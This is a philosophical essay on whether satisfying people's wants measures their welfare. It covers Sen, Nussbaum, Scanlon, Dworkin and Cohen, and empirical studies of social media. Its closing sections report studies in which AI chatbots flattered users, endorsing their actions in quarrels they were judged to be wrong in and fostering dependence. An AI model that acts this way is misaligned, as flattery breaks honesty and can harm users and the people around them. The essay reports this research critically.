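Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should judge people's situations by what they are able to do and be, which is called the capability approach. Sen uses "functionings" for what a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food are both hungry, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. A council that follows this approach would check whether a village can get clean water rather than wait for the villagers to ask for it.

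Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that every constitution should guarantee, and she also sets out the approach in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. Sen never endorsed such a list, though Nussbaum thinks he relies on one in practice. She places her view between the extremes of "subjective welfarism", which gives all existing preferences equal standing and bases social choice on some way of combining them, and "Platonism", which gives people's desires no role in showing what is good. She gives desires a limited role, so it matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not go back.

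Scanlon thinks that satisfying a desire matters only if it brings pleasure or if the desire points to something that is good for other reasons. Nussbaum replies that people are active, striving beings, and that respecting them requires giving some weight to what they seek.

To limit paternalism, she makes capabilities, not functionings, the political goal. The state should ensure that a woman is able to leave a violent husband, but the decision to leave is hers. The approach is still ideal-regarding, because it ranks a village with clean water above an equally satisfied village without it, while a want-regarding principle ranks them equally.

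Clark argues in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that adaptation also has serious, seldom discussed implications for the capability approach. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide which capabilities matter most. The villagers may leave out schooling for girls because no girl they know has been to school, while outsiders may draw up a list that reflects their own habits. People who have long gone without an opportunity may also fail to use it when it comes.

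### Sensible bargains and mistaken diagnoses

The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women in restrictive communities as dupes who have absorbed their oppressors' values. She discusses secluded Muslim women in Delhi who dislike parts of their situation but know that veiling brings them standing and that they would lose a lot by giving it up. She sees them as bargaining with the options they have.

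Suppose such a woman scores staying veiled at 5, going unveiled and losing her family's support at 2, and going unveiled with their support at 9. She chooses the veil, though her wants have not adapted to her circumstances. If an outsider decides that her preferences are deformed and has the veil banned, but her family's attitude doesn't change, she drops from 5 to 2. A council that took her wants seriously would try to make it possible for her to go unveiled and keep her family's support.

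Ordinary judgments seem closer to Narayan's view than to the idea that such women can't think for themselves. *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical study of feminist theories, surveyed lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted, but tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she is, though these judgments could be wrong.

Serene Khader shares Narayan's worry but keeps the concept of an adaptive preference. In her view, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, bad conditions helped to form it, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. She wants development workers to talk to the people concerned before deciding that their preferences are adaptive in this sense. Her definition explicitly relies on a view of flourishing, so people who want to avoid appealing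 to ideals can't use it.

Elizabeth Barnes argues that non-disabled people often misuse the idea that people adapt their preferences to hardship. When a deaf or blind person says she is happy as she is, they tend to conclude that she has made the best of a misfortune. That conclusion assumes that her disability is a misfortune, and her testimony is evidence against that assumption. A hostile majority could dismiss a gay man's contentment by the same reasoning.

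Barnes's objection is much weaker against Nussbaum's account of Andhra Pradesh. The women there changed their minds once they knew of an alternative, and dirty water must also have frustrated other desires of theirs, such as the desire for healthy children. We can conclude that they were badly off without assuming that their earlier contentment was worthless.

### Wants formed under better conditions

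Many of Sen's and Nussbaum's cases are less of a problem for preference satisfaction than they seem. A person who puts up with one option may still prefer another. Jayamma did not complain about her wages, but she would presumably have taken equal pay if the kiln had offered it. A want-regarding council should therefore ask people what they would choose rather than infer satisfaction from their silence. This reply works well for cases where satisfaction is judged by contentment or lack of protest, and it covers Vasanti, who always wanted the violence to stop.

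It doesn't cover a woman who turns down a real offer of equal pay because she believes men should earn more. A want-regarding theorist can extend the idea of informed preference and reply that we should count the wants she would form under better conditions, but someone then has to say which conditions are better.

Brandt tried to answer this without relying on values, through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", but Nussbaum argues that his method fails. By excluding the influence of prestige, reward and punishment, Brandt already favoured independence over deference. He also thought reflection would remove aversions that people get only from their culture, such as one to marrying someone of another race. But children may also need teaching to acquire an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice, and his method could remove those too. In an article on suicide, he judged it irrational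 to kill oneself over a disappointment in love, because one can probably find someone else to like at least as much. Nussbaum calls this a moral position presented as value-free science.

If the council defines better conditions as those in which people get most of what they want, it may teach everyone to have simple desires. It could avoid this by asking people now what wants they hope they or their children will have. That approach is still want-regarding, but a society that admires obedient daughters will then choose to raise more of them. Rawls objected to this dependence on a starting point. If the council instead picks conditions because they are free or equal, regardless of what people want, it has adopted an ideal-regarding principle.

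Mill's test suggests another solution, which is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements and can return to either. If nearly all of them choose the same one, whichever they started with, a council could call it better on their judgment alone. The women in Andhra Pradesh are slight evidence that this happens with clean water. It may not happen with factories and workshops, or with religious and secular ways of life, where people may prefer whichever they have known longest. Studies that followed people who moved in both directions would show how often a council can decide without appealing to an ideal.

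They would not settle whether deprivation matters apart from what people want. Nussbaum thinks it would still matter in a population reliably adapted to a very low standard of living. Suppose these people have never wanted more food, and no information or experience would make them want it. A strict want-regarding theorist can object to their hunger if it frustrates something else they want, such as a long life. But if they have adapted to early death as well, the theorist has to say that nothing is wrong.

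## Which wants have a claim on other people

A person who has stopped wanting food may still have a claim to it. Someone else may want a thing badly, and benefit from getting it, although other people seem to owe him little help. If so, a council can't work out what people owe each other just by measuring how strongly they want things, even after it has corrected every mistake behind those wants.

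### A monument or a meal

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Preference and urgency* (1975), described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon allowed that the man may have some claim to strangers' help with the monument. But he denied that this claim is as strong as a claim to help getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help require as much from the strangers and the man cares just as much about the monument.

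Suppose a council has $500 left in its relief fund. The man wants it spent on stone for his monument, which he scores at 10, and a hungry neighbour wants it spent on food, which she scores at 9. If the council follows the scores, it buys the stone. Scanlon would buy the food, because he thinks the strength of a claim depends on what the interest is, and food is more urgent than a monument. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise.

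Scanlon's point is about what strangers have reason to do, and it could hold even if the monument would be as good for the man as food. Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast between a bad headache, which gives anyone a reason to want it to stop, and a wish to climb Kilimanjaro, which gives other people little reason to care whether the climber succeeds.

Fehige and Wessels share the view that welfare depends only on preferences. A defender of this view can reply that anyone who cares about this man should care about what he cares about. The reply is strong if he is the only person the council can help, since it would be odd to insist on giving him food that he would gladly swap for stone. It is much weaker if helping him build his monument means his neighbour goes without dinner, because she could fairly ask why she should go hungry for the sake of his devotion.

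We favour urgent needs partly for practical reasons. A doctor can confirm that someone is malnourished, but nobody can check whether someone's desire for a monument really deserves a 10, and a fund that paid out by strength of feeling would encourage people to exaggerate. Yet most people would probably still feed the neighbour if they knew both scores were accurate.

It is harder to say what makes an interest urgent. Scanlon himself called the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is urgent only because people have a strong claim to it, its urgency can't explain why the claim is strong. In a 1978 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, Scanlon considered a rule that always puts the most urgent interests first, and pointed out that its plausibility depends on how we rank those interests. Under a strict version, one hungry person would get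 a slightly larger meal before anyone else got an education.

Scanlon's standard is ideal-regarding by the invariance test, because it can rank food above a monument when their preference scores are equal. But it isn't perfectionist, since it gives a man who counts blades of grass the same claim to a meal as a poet.

### Expensive tastes

Some people need far more than others to reach the same level of satisfaction. Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Suppose the first needs $10 a day and the second needs $60 to reach the same level of welfare. A council with $70 a day to divide between them would have to give the second person six times as much as the first to make them equally well off.

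Rawls thought this unfair. He argued that citizens play some part in forming their tastes, and that compensating them for costly ones treats them as "passive carriers of desires". He would give people fair shares of primary goods and expect them to adjust their aims to those shares. Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion with the example of Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. Dworkin wanted to equalise resources, not welfare. He would compensate people for disabilities and for cravings they wish they didn't have, but not for tastes they identify with.

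The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, would also refuse Louis, but only because Louis chose his taste. Cohen compared him with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Fishing, which Fred loves, is cheap enough for Paul, but Paul can't help hating it. Cohen thought equality required a subsidy for Paul's photography, because people can be unlucky in their tastes just as they can in their health.

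Cohen also found a tension in Rawls's theory. Rawls would not reward effort as such, because he thought that it depends partly on natural gifts and circumstances, and that nobody can separate this good fortune from genuine striving. But if people are also only partly responsible for their tastes, it is unclear why they should bear the whole cost of them.

Another of Cohen's examples counts against both Dworkin and anyone who looks only at satisfaction. A man's legs are paralysed, but he is so cheerful that he is happier than most people. Cohen thought egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair to make up for his lack of capacity, without first asking how happy he is. The same man can move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen would give him the medicine too, even though his arms work well. He concluded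 that people should have equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare. He admitted that he had no systematic account of what counts as an advantage, and he disliked the mixture himself.

Scanlon doubted that choice matters as much as Cohen believed. He thought a person with a passion for photography had the same claim on others for help in pursuing it whether the passion came from a deliberate decision or a series of chance encounters. In his view, an interest that people can choose is one they might never have had, which shows that it is peripheral from an objective point of view. Cohen replied by imagining two people with the same expensive, permanent interest. One took it up knowing what it would cost, and the other acquired it before an unforeseeable rise in the price. Cohen would give the second person more help as a matter of justice. He also doubted that an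 interest must be universal to be urgent, since religious interests seem urgent for religious people even though others have no religion.

Scanlon gave a better example, a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. He may never have chosen his religion, but it would be odd to offer him compensation for guilt he thinks he ought to feel. Cohen therefore revised his principle to cover only disadvantages that people did not choose and would choose to be without. Lovers of Alban Berg's difficult music still qualify, because they value the music and not its high price. The revised principle could thus support a public concert hall without ranking Berg above bebop. The monument builder may qualify too, unless his god demands a monument because it is expensive.

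Cohen argues convincingly that bad luck can give someone a claim, but it doesn't determine how strong the claim is. Paul and the hungry neighbour are both unlucky, yet nearly everyone would help the neighbour first. Cohen accepted that deciding what counts as an advantage, and how large it is, requires some objective assessment. So although he and Scanlon disagree about choice, they agree that how strongly someone wants something doesn't settle what other people owe them.

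### Wants about other people's lives

Barry separated privately oriented wants, which concern what happens to oneself or one's family, from publicly oriented wants, which concern what happens to people more generally. The push-pin players' wish for a hall to play in is privately oriented, while a wish that the whole town live in racially mixed neighbourhoods is publicly oriented.

Publicly oriented wants create a puzzle, because an ideal becomes a want as soon as someone holds it. In the original vote on the town's building, push-pin led poetry by 25 to 24. Suppose one push-pin player believes every town ought to have a place for poetry, though he would never go there himself, and his wish for one has a strength of 2. If the council counts this wish, poetry wins by 26 to 25, and his ideal has decided the result even though the council has no view about the worth of poetry.

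Want-regarding and ideal-regarding principles still differ. The council gives the player's ideal a weight of 2 only because he holds it that strongly, and would give it no weight if he changed his mind, whereas a perfectionist council would favour poetry regardless. But counting his conviction as a want misrepresents it, as it did with the devout resident's request for a chapel.

A council could leave publicly oriented wants out of its calculations and let people argue for their ideals at public meetings instead. This works well for opinions about policy, but many wants about other people, such as a woman's longing for her old friend to recover, are closer to affection.

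### Dworkin's charge of double counting

Dworkin argued that counting wants about other people is unfair, even by utilitarian standards. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. He thought utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, and that it stops doing so if it counts external preferences.

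One of Dworkin's examples was a swimming pool supported by people who don't swim. Suppose two swimmers each score a pool at 6, and two theatregoers each score a theatre at 7. The theatre wins by 14 to 12. A fifth resident will use neither, but she admires athletes and scores the pool at 3, so the pool now wins by 15 to 14. According to Dworkin, the swimmers' interests have counted twice, once through their own preferences and again through hers.

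The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked this argument in a 1979 essay, also in Nino's collection. He pointed out that the council has counted each resident's preference once, and that leaving out the fifth resident's would undercount her. He added that disinterested support from heterosexuals may well have been decisive in 1967, when England reformed its law against homosexual acts. He could not see how the reform's opponents could complain that counting this support treated them as less than equal.

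Hart is right about the pool. Dworkin later gave a better example, in which some people want the preferences of a woman called Sarah to count twice. Suppose Sarah scores one plan at 5 and her neighbour scores another at 7. Two admirers of Sarah score her plan at 1.5 each, purely because they think she should count for more, and it wins by 8 to 7. The council meant to count everyone equally but has partly acted on the theory that Sarah counts for more. It has good reason to exclude such preferences because they contradict its own principle, but that reason doesn't apply to an admiration for athletes.

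Dworkin was mostly concerned with hostile preferences, such as a majority's wish to forbid certain sexual relationships. Hart observed that these preferences don't even appear to involve double counting, since the majority isn't adding its support to anyone else's personal preference. Dworkin's real objection seems to be that such laws treat the minority's way of life as contemptible. Hart replied that losing a vote need not imply contempt. It may only mean "You and your supporters are too few", and a minority can try to win more support, as the English reformers did after several defeats.

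That fairly describes some defeats, but it is little comfort to someone who faces prison until public opinion changes. Hart accepted that a fair procedure can produce unjust results. He thought the better explanation was that some liberties are too valuable for any majority to remove, however it counts the votes.

Dworkin instead identified rights by asking which liberties external preferences were likely to defeat. Hart noticed that this would give people fewer rights as their society became more tolerant, and none against a tyrant who never claimed to serve the general welfare. Sartorius (1981) similarly concluded in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism* that Dworkin stayed too close to utilitarianism to take rights seriously enough.

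Dworkin's filter also lets through some wants that many people would reject. He would exclude a white student's preference for white company if it rests on prejudice. But if the student wants law schools to exclude black applicants only because that would improve his own chances, Dworkin classes this as a personal preference, which counts. The distinction between personal and external preferences therefore doesn't separate wants that have a claim on others from wants that have none.

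### Prude, Lewd and the book

Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that satisfying wants about other people can conflict with personal liberty even when everyone agrees. He tested the Pareto principle against a very weak form of liberty, which holds that society should leave some matters to you, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours would like to decide for you.

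His best-known example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or neither does.

| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A book passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these rankings. Prude dislikes such books but thinks it less dangerous to read this one himself than to let Lewd have it. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

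Now suppose that each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, if the other isn't reading it.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision belongs to Prude. He prefers that nobody reads it, so that is socially better.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the decision belongs to Lewd. He prefers to read it, so that is socially better.
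3. If the choice is between Prude reading it and Lewd reading it, both men prefer that Prude reads it. By the Pareto principle, that is socially better.

Prude reading is therefore better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading. This ranking is circular (Econlib), so whichever option society picks, another is better.

Sen proved that any method of social choice that accepts every possible set of preferences, satisfies the Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each will sometimes produce a cycle. The result doesn't depend on comparing how strongly people want things, so better measurement can't remove it. The philosopher Hun Chung later extended the theorem, showing that the conflict can still arise when people understand and describe the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance,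 some had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften the conflict.

### Ways out of the paradox

Sen himself responded by limiting the Pareto principle. As Chang reports, he accepted that a community's unanimous preferences have great importance but inferred "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". Kaplow and Shavell later drew the opposite conclusion, treating conflicts with the principle as a reason to give up ideals. Sen's response is plausible here because Prude's and Lewd's shared preference for Prude reading the book over Lewd reading it depends on meddling. Prude wants to protect Lewd from the book, and Lewd wants to inflict it on Prude.

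Removing the meddling preferences also removes the cycle. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Prude prefers not to read the book and Lewd prefers to read it. Both then prefer Lewd reading it to Prude reading it, which reverses their original unanimous preference. The best outcome is that Lewd reads it, as most liberals would expect. But this method also excludes kind external preferences, unless somebody decides which external preferences to keep.

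Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude uses his right to refuse the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. On Gibbard's view, Prude therefore waives his right and reads the book, which ends the cycle. Chang defends a solution of this kind and argues that alienable rights follow naturally from familiar liberal principles.

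This seems right if the two men actually make a bargain, since someone who values liberty has no obvious reason to stop them. It is less attractive if a legislature infers from their preferences that Prude has waived his right and orders him to read. The bargain would also be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would prefer not to read it, so somebody might have to watch him to make sure he does.

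The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the assumption that rights rank outcomes. In his view, rights give people control over their own actions, and society chooses only among the options that remain. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and society has nothing left to decide. Nozick's account describes ordinary rights well, but it doesn't remove the conflict of values. The two men end up with an outcome that both like less than one they could have had, which is still a social loss under the Pareto principle. The economist James Buchanan also criticised Sen's treatment of rights, and Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces the debate from the 1970s to the 1990s.

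One could also assume that people rarely have preferences like these, since the cycle never appears if preferences are tolerant enough. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that restricting preferences in this way does not easily solve the problem for Philip Pettit's republican theory, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. This is a good reason to doubt the solution more generally, because a right to read what you like matters most when your neighbours want to stop you.

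The theorem shows that a society can't both defer to every unanimous preference and guarantee even two people a small area of private choice, whatever people want. It doesn't show which assumption to abandon, but anyone who keeps the guarantee must accept that some wants don't count in the usual way, even when everybody shares them.

### The same satisfaction reached by different means

Sen's paradox concerns people's rankings. In 1979, he argued that even full information about everyone's welfare would leave out something that matters morally. Chang describes Sen's example, which compares two changes from the same starting point.

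| Situation | Poorer person | Richer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| After a redistributive tax | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| After the government permits torture | 7 | 8 | 15 |

In the second situation, the government taxes the richer person and gives the money to the poorer one. In the third, there is no tax, but the government lets the poorer person torture the richer one and enjoy it. Each person has the same welfare as under the tax, so a welfarist must rank the two situations equally. A welfarist who approves of the tax because it raises total welfare, or because it raises the lowest score from 4 to 7, as maximin requires, must therefore approve of the torture too.

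The British philosopher R. M. Hare answered objections like these by saying that the cases are too fantastic to test a moral theory. He conceded that if Nazis' desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the resulting suffering, utilitarianism would require satisfying it, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazis had desires that strong. Chang answers that the desires need not be unusually strong, because more persecutors or fewer victims would have the same effect. Hare's reply also misses part of Sen's point. If torture and taxation differ morally when their scores are the same, the scores leave something out, even if equal scores are rare in practice.

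A utilitarian can avoid approving of torture by excluding sadistic pleasure, as Harsanyi did with malice. But this doesn't cover every case. Suppose the government forcibly takes one of the richer person's kidneys and gives it to the poorer person, who is ill and bears no malice. If the scores are again 7 and 8, most people would still object far more than they would to the tax. Their objection must be to what the government did to the richer person, not to the poorer person's motive.

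### What could settle the disagreement

A supporter of counting wants by their strength could best answer these cases by showing that hidden differences in satisfaction explain our judgments. Perhaps we favour food over monuments because hunger ruins everything else a person wants to do, and object to taking kidneys because everyone would live in fear of the surgeon. Psychologists could test part of this explanation by describing the side effects and seeing whether people's judgments change. If people still favour food when they understand that the total satisfaction is the same, the explanation doesn't account for what they believe. Their belief might still be wrong, since a survey can't show what people owe each other.

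Those who side with Scanlon need a reason to treat some interests as urgent without already assuming that people have a right to them. They could ask which interests people would agree to protect for strangers whose religion and tastes they don't share. Food and freedom from pain would probably pass this test, but a particular monument probably wouldn't. Photography and concert halls are harder to judge, and people who think carefully may never agree about them.

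If each person had a fair share of resources, people would have less need to agree about everything else. The believer could spend his share on stone and the epicure hers on wine, without asking strangers to judge either pursuit. But someone would still have to decide whether the man in the wheelchair, the person in pain and the frustrated photographer should get larger shares, and how much larger. The strength of their wants is relevant evidence, especially about pain, but it isn't enough to decide this.

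## Evidence on whether people choose what benefits them

If preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman argued, it matters how good that evidence is. Researchers have tested this by comparing what people choose or rate highly with other measures of how their lives are going.

If people choose something that lowers their score on a happiness questionnaire, they may have chosen badly, or they may care about something the questionnaire leaves out. Suppose Ann opens an app every evening and later wishes she hadn't. That is a reason to distrust her actual choices. It is a reason to distrust her informed preference only if she would still open the app knowing all its effects, and would still be worse off. This is hard to show by experiment, because anyone who thinks a person's good consists in getting what she would want if informed will deny that it can happen.

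### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative national sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows six. They asked which option people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most respondents answered both questions, and their answers matched 83 percent of the time.

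The students' answers show how much this depended on the decision. The figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Options | Same answer to both questions | Expected the first to be happier, chose the second | Expected the second to be happier, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college or selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
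| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

For careers, these mismatches ran almost entirely one way. Careless answers alone should produce mismatches about equally in both directions, as was the case for fruit. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as sleep, friends or a shorter commute, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

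Only 7 percent of the students said that any such mismatches in their answers were mistakes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were trading their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against long-term success. Some psychologists had instead interpreted similar mismatches as mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things they can count and too little to how an option will feel. Expected happiness was still by far the best predictor of what the students chose, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also mattered.

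Weakness of will explains some of the gap between what people choose and what they expect to make them happier. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they would want themselves to choose, 28 percent of the answers differed from what people expected to choose. But purpose and the other aims still mattered after the researchers set those cases aside. Asking the same person about both choice and happiness also seems to exaggerate the gap. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

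The survey asked about hypothetical choices and predicted happiness, so it can't show whether the better-paid job would in fact have made anyone less happy. It is weak evidence against raw choice and no evidence against informed preference, since most of these people seem to have known what they were giving up. It is better evidence against treating a happiness score as a measure of what people want. In a small pilot, students compared a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they haven't. Among students who chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, more chose the one with the freedoms than the one without. A government that maximised happiness scores would overrule the students who chose the freedoms, though they don't seem to have been mistaken.

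### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments with social media improve on the survey because participants make real choices and report how they feel afterwards. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked more than 2,700 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day on the site, according to Stanford Magazine's *What If You Unfriended Facebook*. The researchers randomly selected some of those willing to leave for about $100 or less, paid them to deactivate their accounts, and compared them with the rest of that group.

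The people who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to a little above the 53rd percentile. They spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. Their political views became less polarised, and they knew less about the news. When the experiment ended and they could return, they used Facebook much less than before.

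People demanded money to give up Facebook for four weeks and then felt a little better without it, which is evidence against treating their raw choices as a guide to what benefits them. The size of the error is less clear. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment people required to stay away fell by 14 percent after the four weeks. That drop is consistent with both of the statements Allcott and colleagues made about the bias in people's valuations. In an earlier version of the study, they judged that any bias was probably minor next to the large benefit Facebook provides. In the published version, they stressed instead that the usual measures may overstate that benefit.

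A month without Facebook is about as close as an experiment can come to giving users full information about life without it. Afterward, users still asked for most of their original price to stay off it, so the study doesn't show that their informed preference was to leave. It's also unclear whether the 14 percent drop in price corrected a mistake, because time away may have changed people's tastes, much as Elster's city-dweller comes to prefer the country after moving there. A user who wants to follow the news also loses something by leaving, and questions about happiness don't measure that loss.

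*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a similar experiment that Hunt Allcott and a larger team ran before the 2020 presidential election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some users left the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. With samples this large, the effects are unlikely to be chance, but they would move a person in the middle of the population up by only about two percentiles. Someone who uses an account to stay in touch with a distant sister could know about this effect and still reasonably keep the account.

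### Wanting everyone to quit

People may also stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram if other students kept their accounts. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

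These answers are consistent. Suppose a student rates her life 4 if everyone uses the platform, 1 if she alone is off it, and 5 if nobody uses it. She stays on because she would be worse off leaving alone, although she would be happiest if the platform disappeared. Her choice is sensible and may be fully informed, but she can't get what she most wants by acting alone.

The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring from people's individual purchases and habits that a product benefits them. But it is not evidence against satisfying preferences, informed or otherwise, because the case against the platform is based entirely on what the students said they would pay. A want-regarding council could try to close the platform because of those answers, though it would also have to count the preferences of the students who would miss it.

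Clicks can misrepresent what people want even without this kind of trap. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking system, which ordered posts largely by how likely users were to respond to them, for example with a like or a reply. Compared with a chronological feed, it showed people more angry posts and more attacks on the other political side, which readers said made them feel worse about that side. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts the system had picked for them.

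This counts against raw choice if a click is a choice, but a reader may click on an insult the way people look at a car crash. Heathwood would say that such a reader is disposed to look without finding the post truly appealing. The researchers also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences, though users may say what sounds respectable rather than what they want. This ranking reduced the hostility, but it may also have left people with fewer posts from the other side. Whether that would benefit them depends on how much it matters to hear from opponents they would rather avoid.

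### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people now ask AI chatbots for personal advice, and their ratings of the answers raise the same question as clicks. The main worry is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them on average.

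Two experiments then measured the effects of such advice. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

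| Effect of supportive advice, compared with critical advice | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the system again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* in March, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. Telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI raised their opinion of it, but did not significantly change how much supportive advice swayed them. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read supportive advice.

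If good advice leads people to make amends, the ratings would be a poor guide to it. But an apology mostly benefits the person who receives it. Someone who avoids apologising to his sister may get exactly what he wants, and even be better off, while she goes without the apology she deserves. To that extent, the experiments show a conflict between two people's interests rather than users misjudging their own.

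Willingness to apologise is also a doubtful measure when nobody knows who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had at least judged the writer to be wrong, but in the real ones the critical chatbot condemned people whatever they had done, so some of the extra willingness to apologise may have come from undeserved guilt. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The ratings have the same problem, since people unsurprisingly prefer support to being told that they behaved badly.

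The experiments do give a reason to distrust raw ratings. Participants called the supportive chatbot objective, fair or unbiased about as often as others did the critical one, although it had instructions to take their side. If they liked its advice partly because they thought it was impartial, their approval rested on a false belief, like the hiker's wish to drink from the polluted river, and an informed-preference theorist would discount it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop liking such advice once they can see the flattery, but the experiments did not test this.

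### Preferring to feel understood

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (May 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one supportive, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

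A separate experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with an assigned chatbot, and a control group used none. People with a supportive chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their offline social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their overall emotional well-being was no different. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

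This is modest evidence against relying on people's raw choices. The 500 people chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, and couldn't have known how three weeks of support might affect their view of their friends. It isn't evidence against relying on informed preferences, because nobody asked whether they would still choose the supportive chatbot after hearing about the effect. Many might, since the effect was small. The researchers also picked topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the difference between the chatbots may be smaller in everyday use.

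Lower satisfaction isn't always a loss, as when women in Andhra Pradesh learned to expect clean water. Satisfaction among people with the supportive chatbot seems to have fallen partly because they compared it with the people they knew and felt almost as well understood by it. They may have noticed for the first time how little their friends listened. Less happily, they may have come to expect a kind of agreement that no honest friend would give. The satisfaction score is the same in either case, so choosing between the explanations requires a view about what friends owe each other.

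Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether one supportive conversation makes people judge the other person in a quarrel more harshly. Among 1,099 people, those who talked to the supportive chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and understood that person's point of view no less well. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that criticism accounts for part of the large effects in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

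### When extra flattery lowers the ratings

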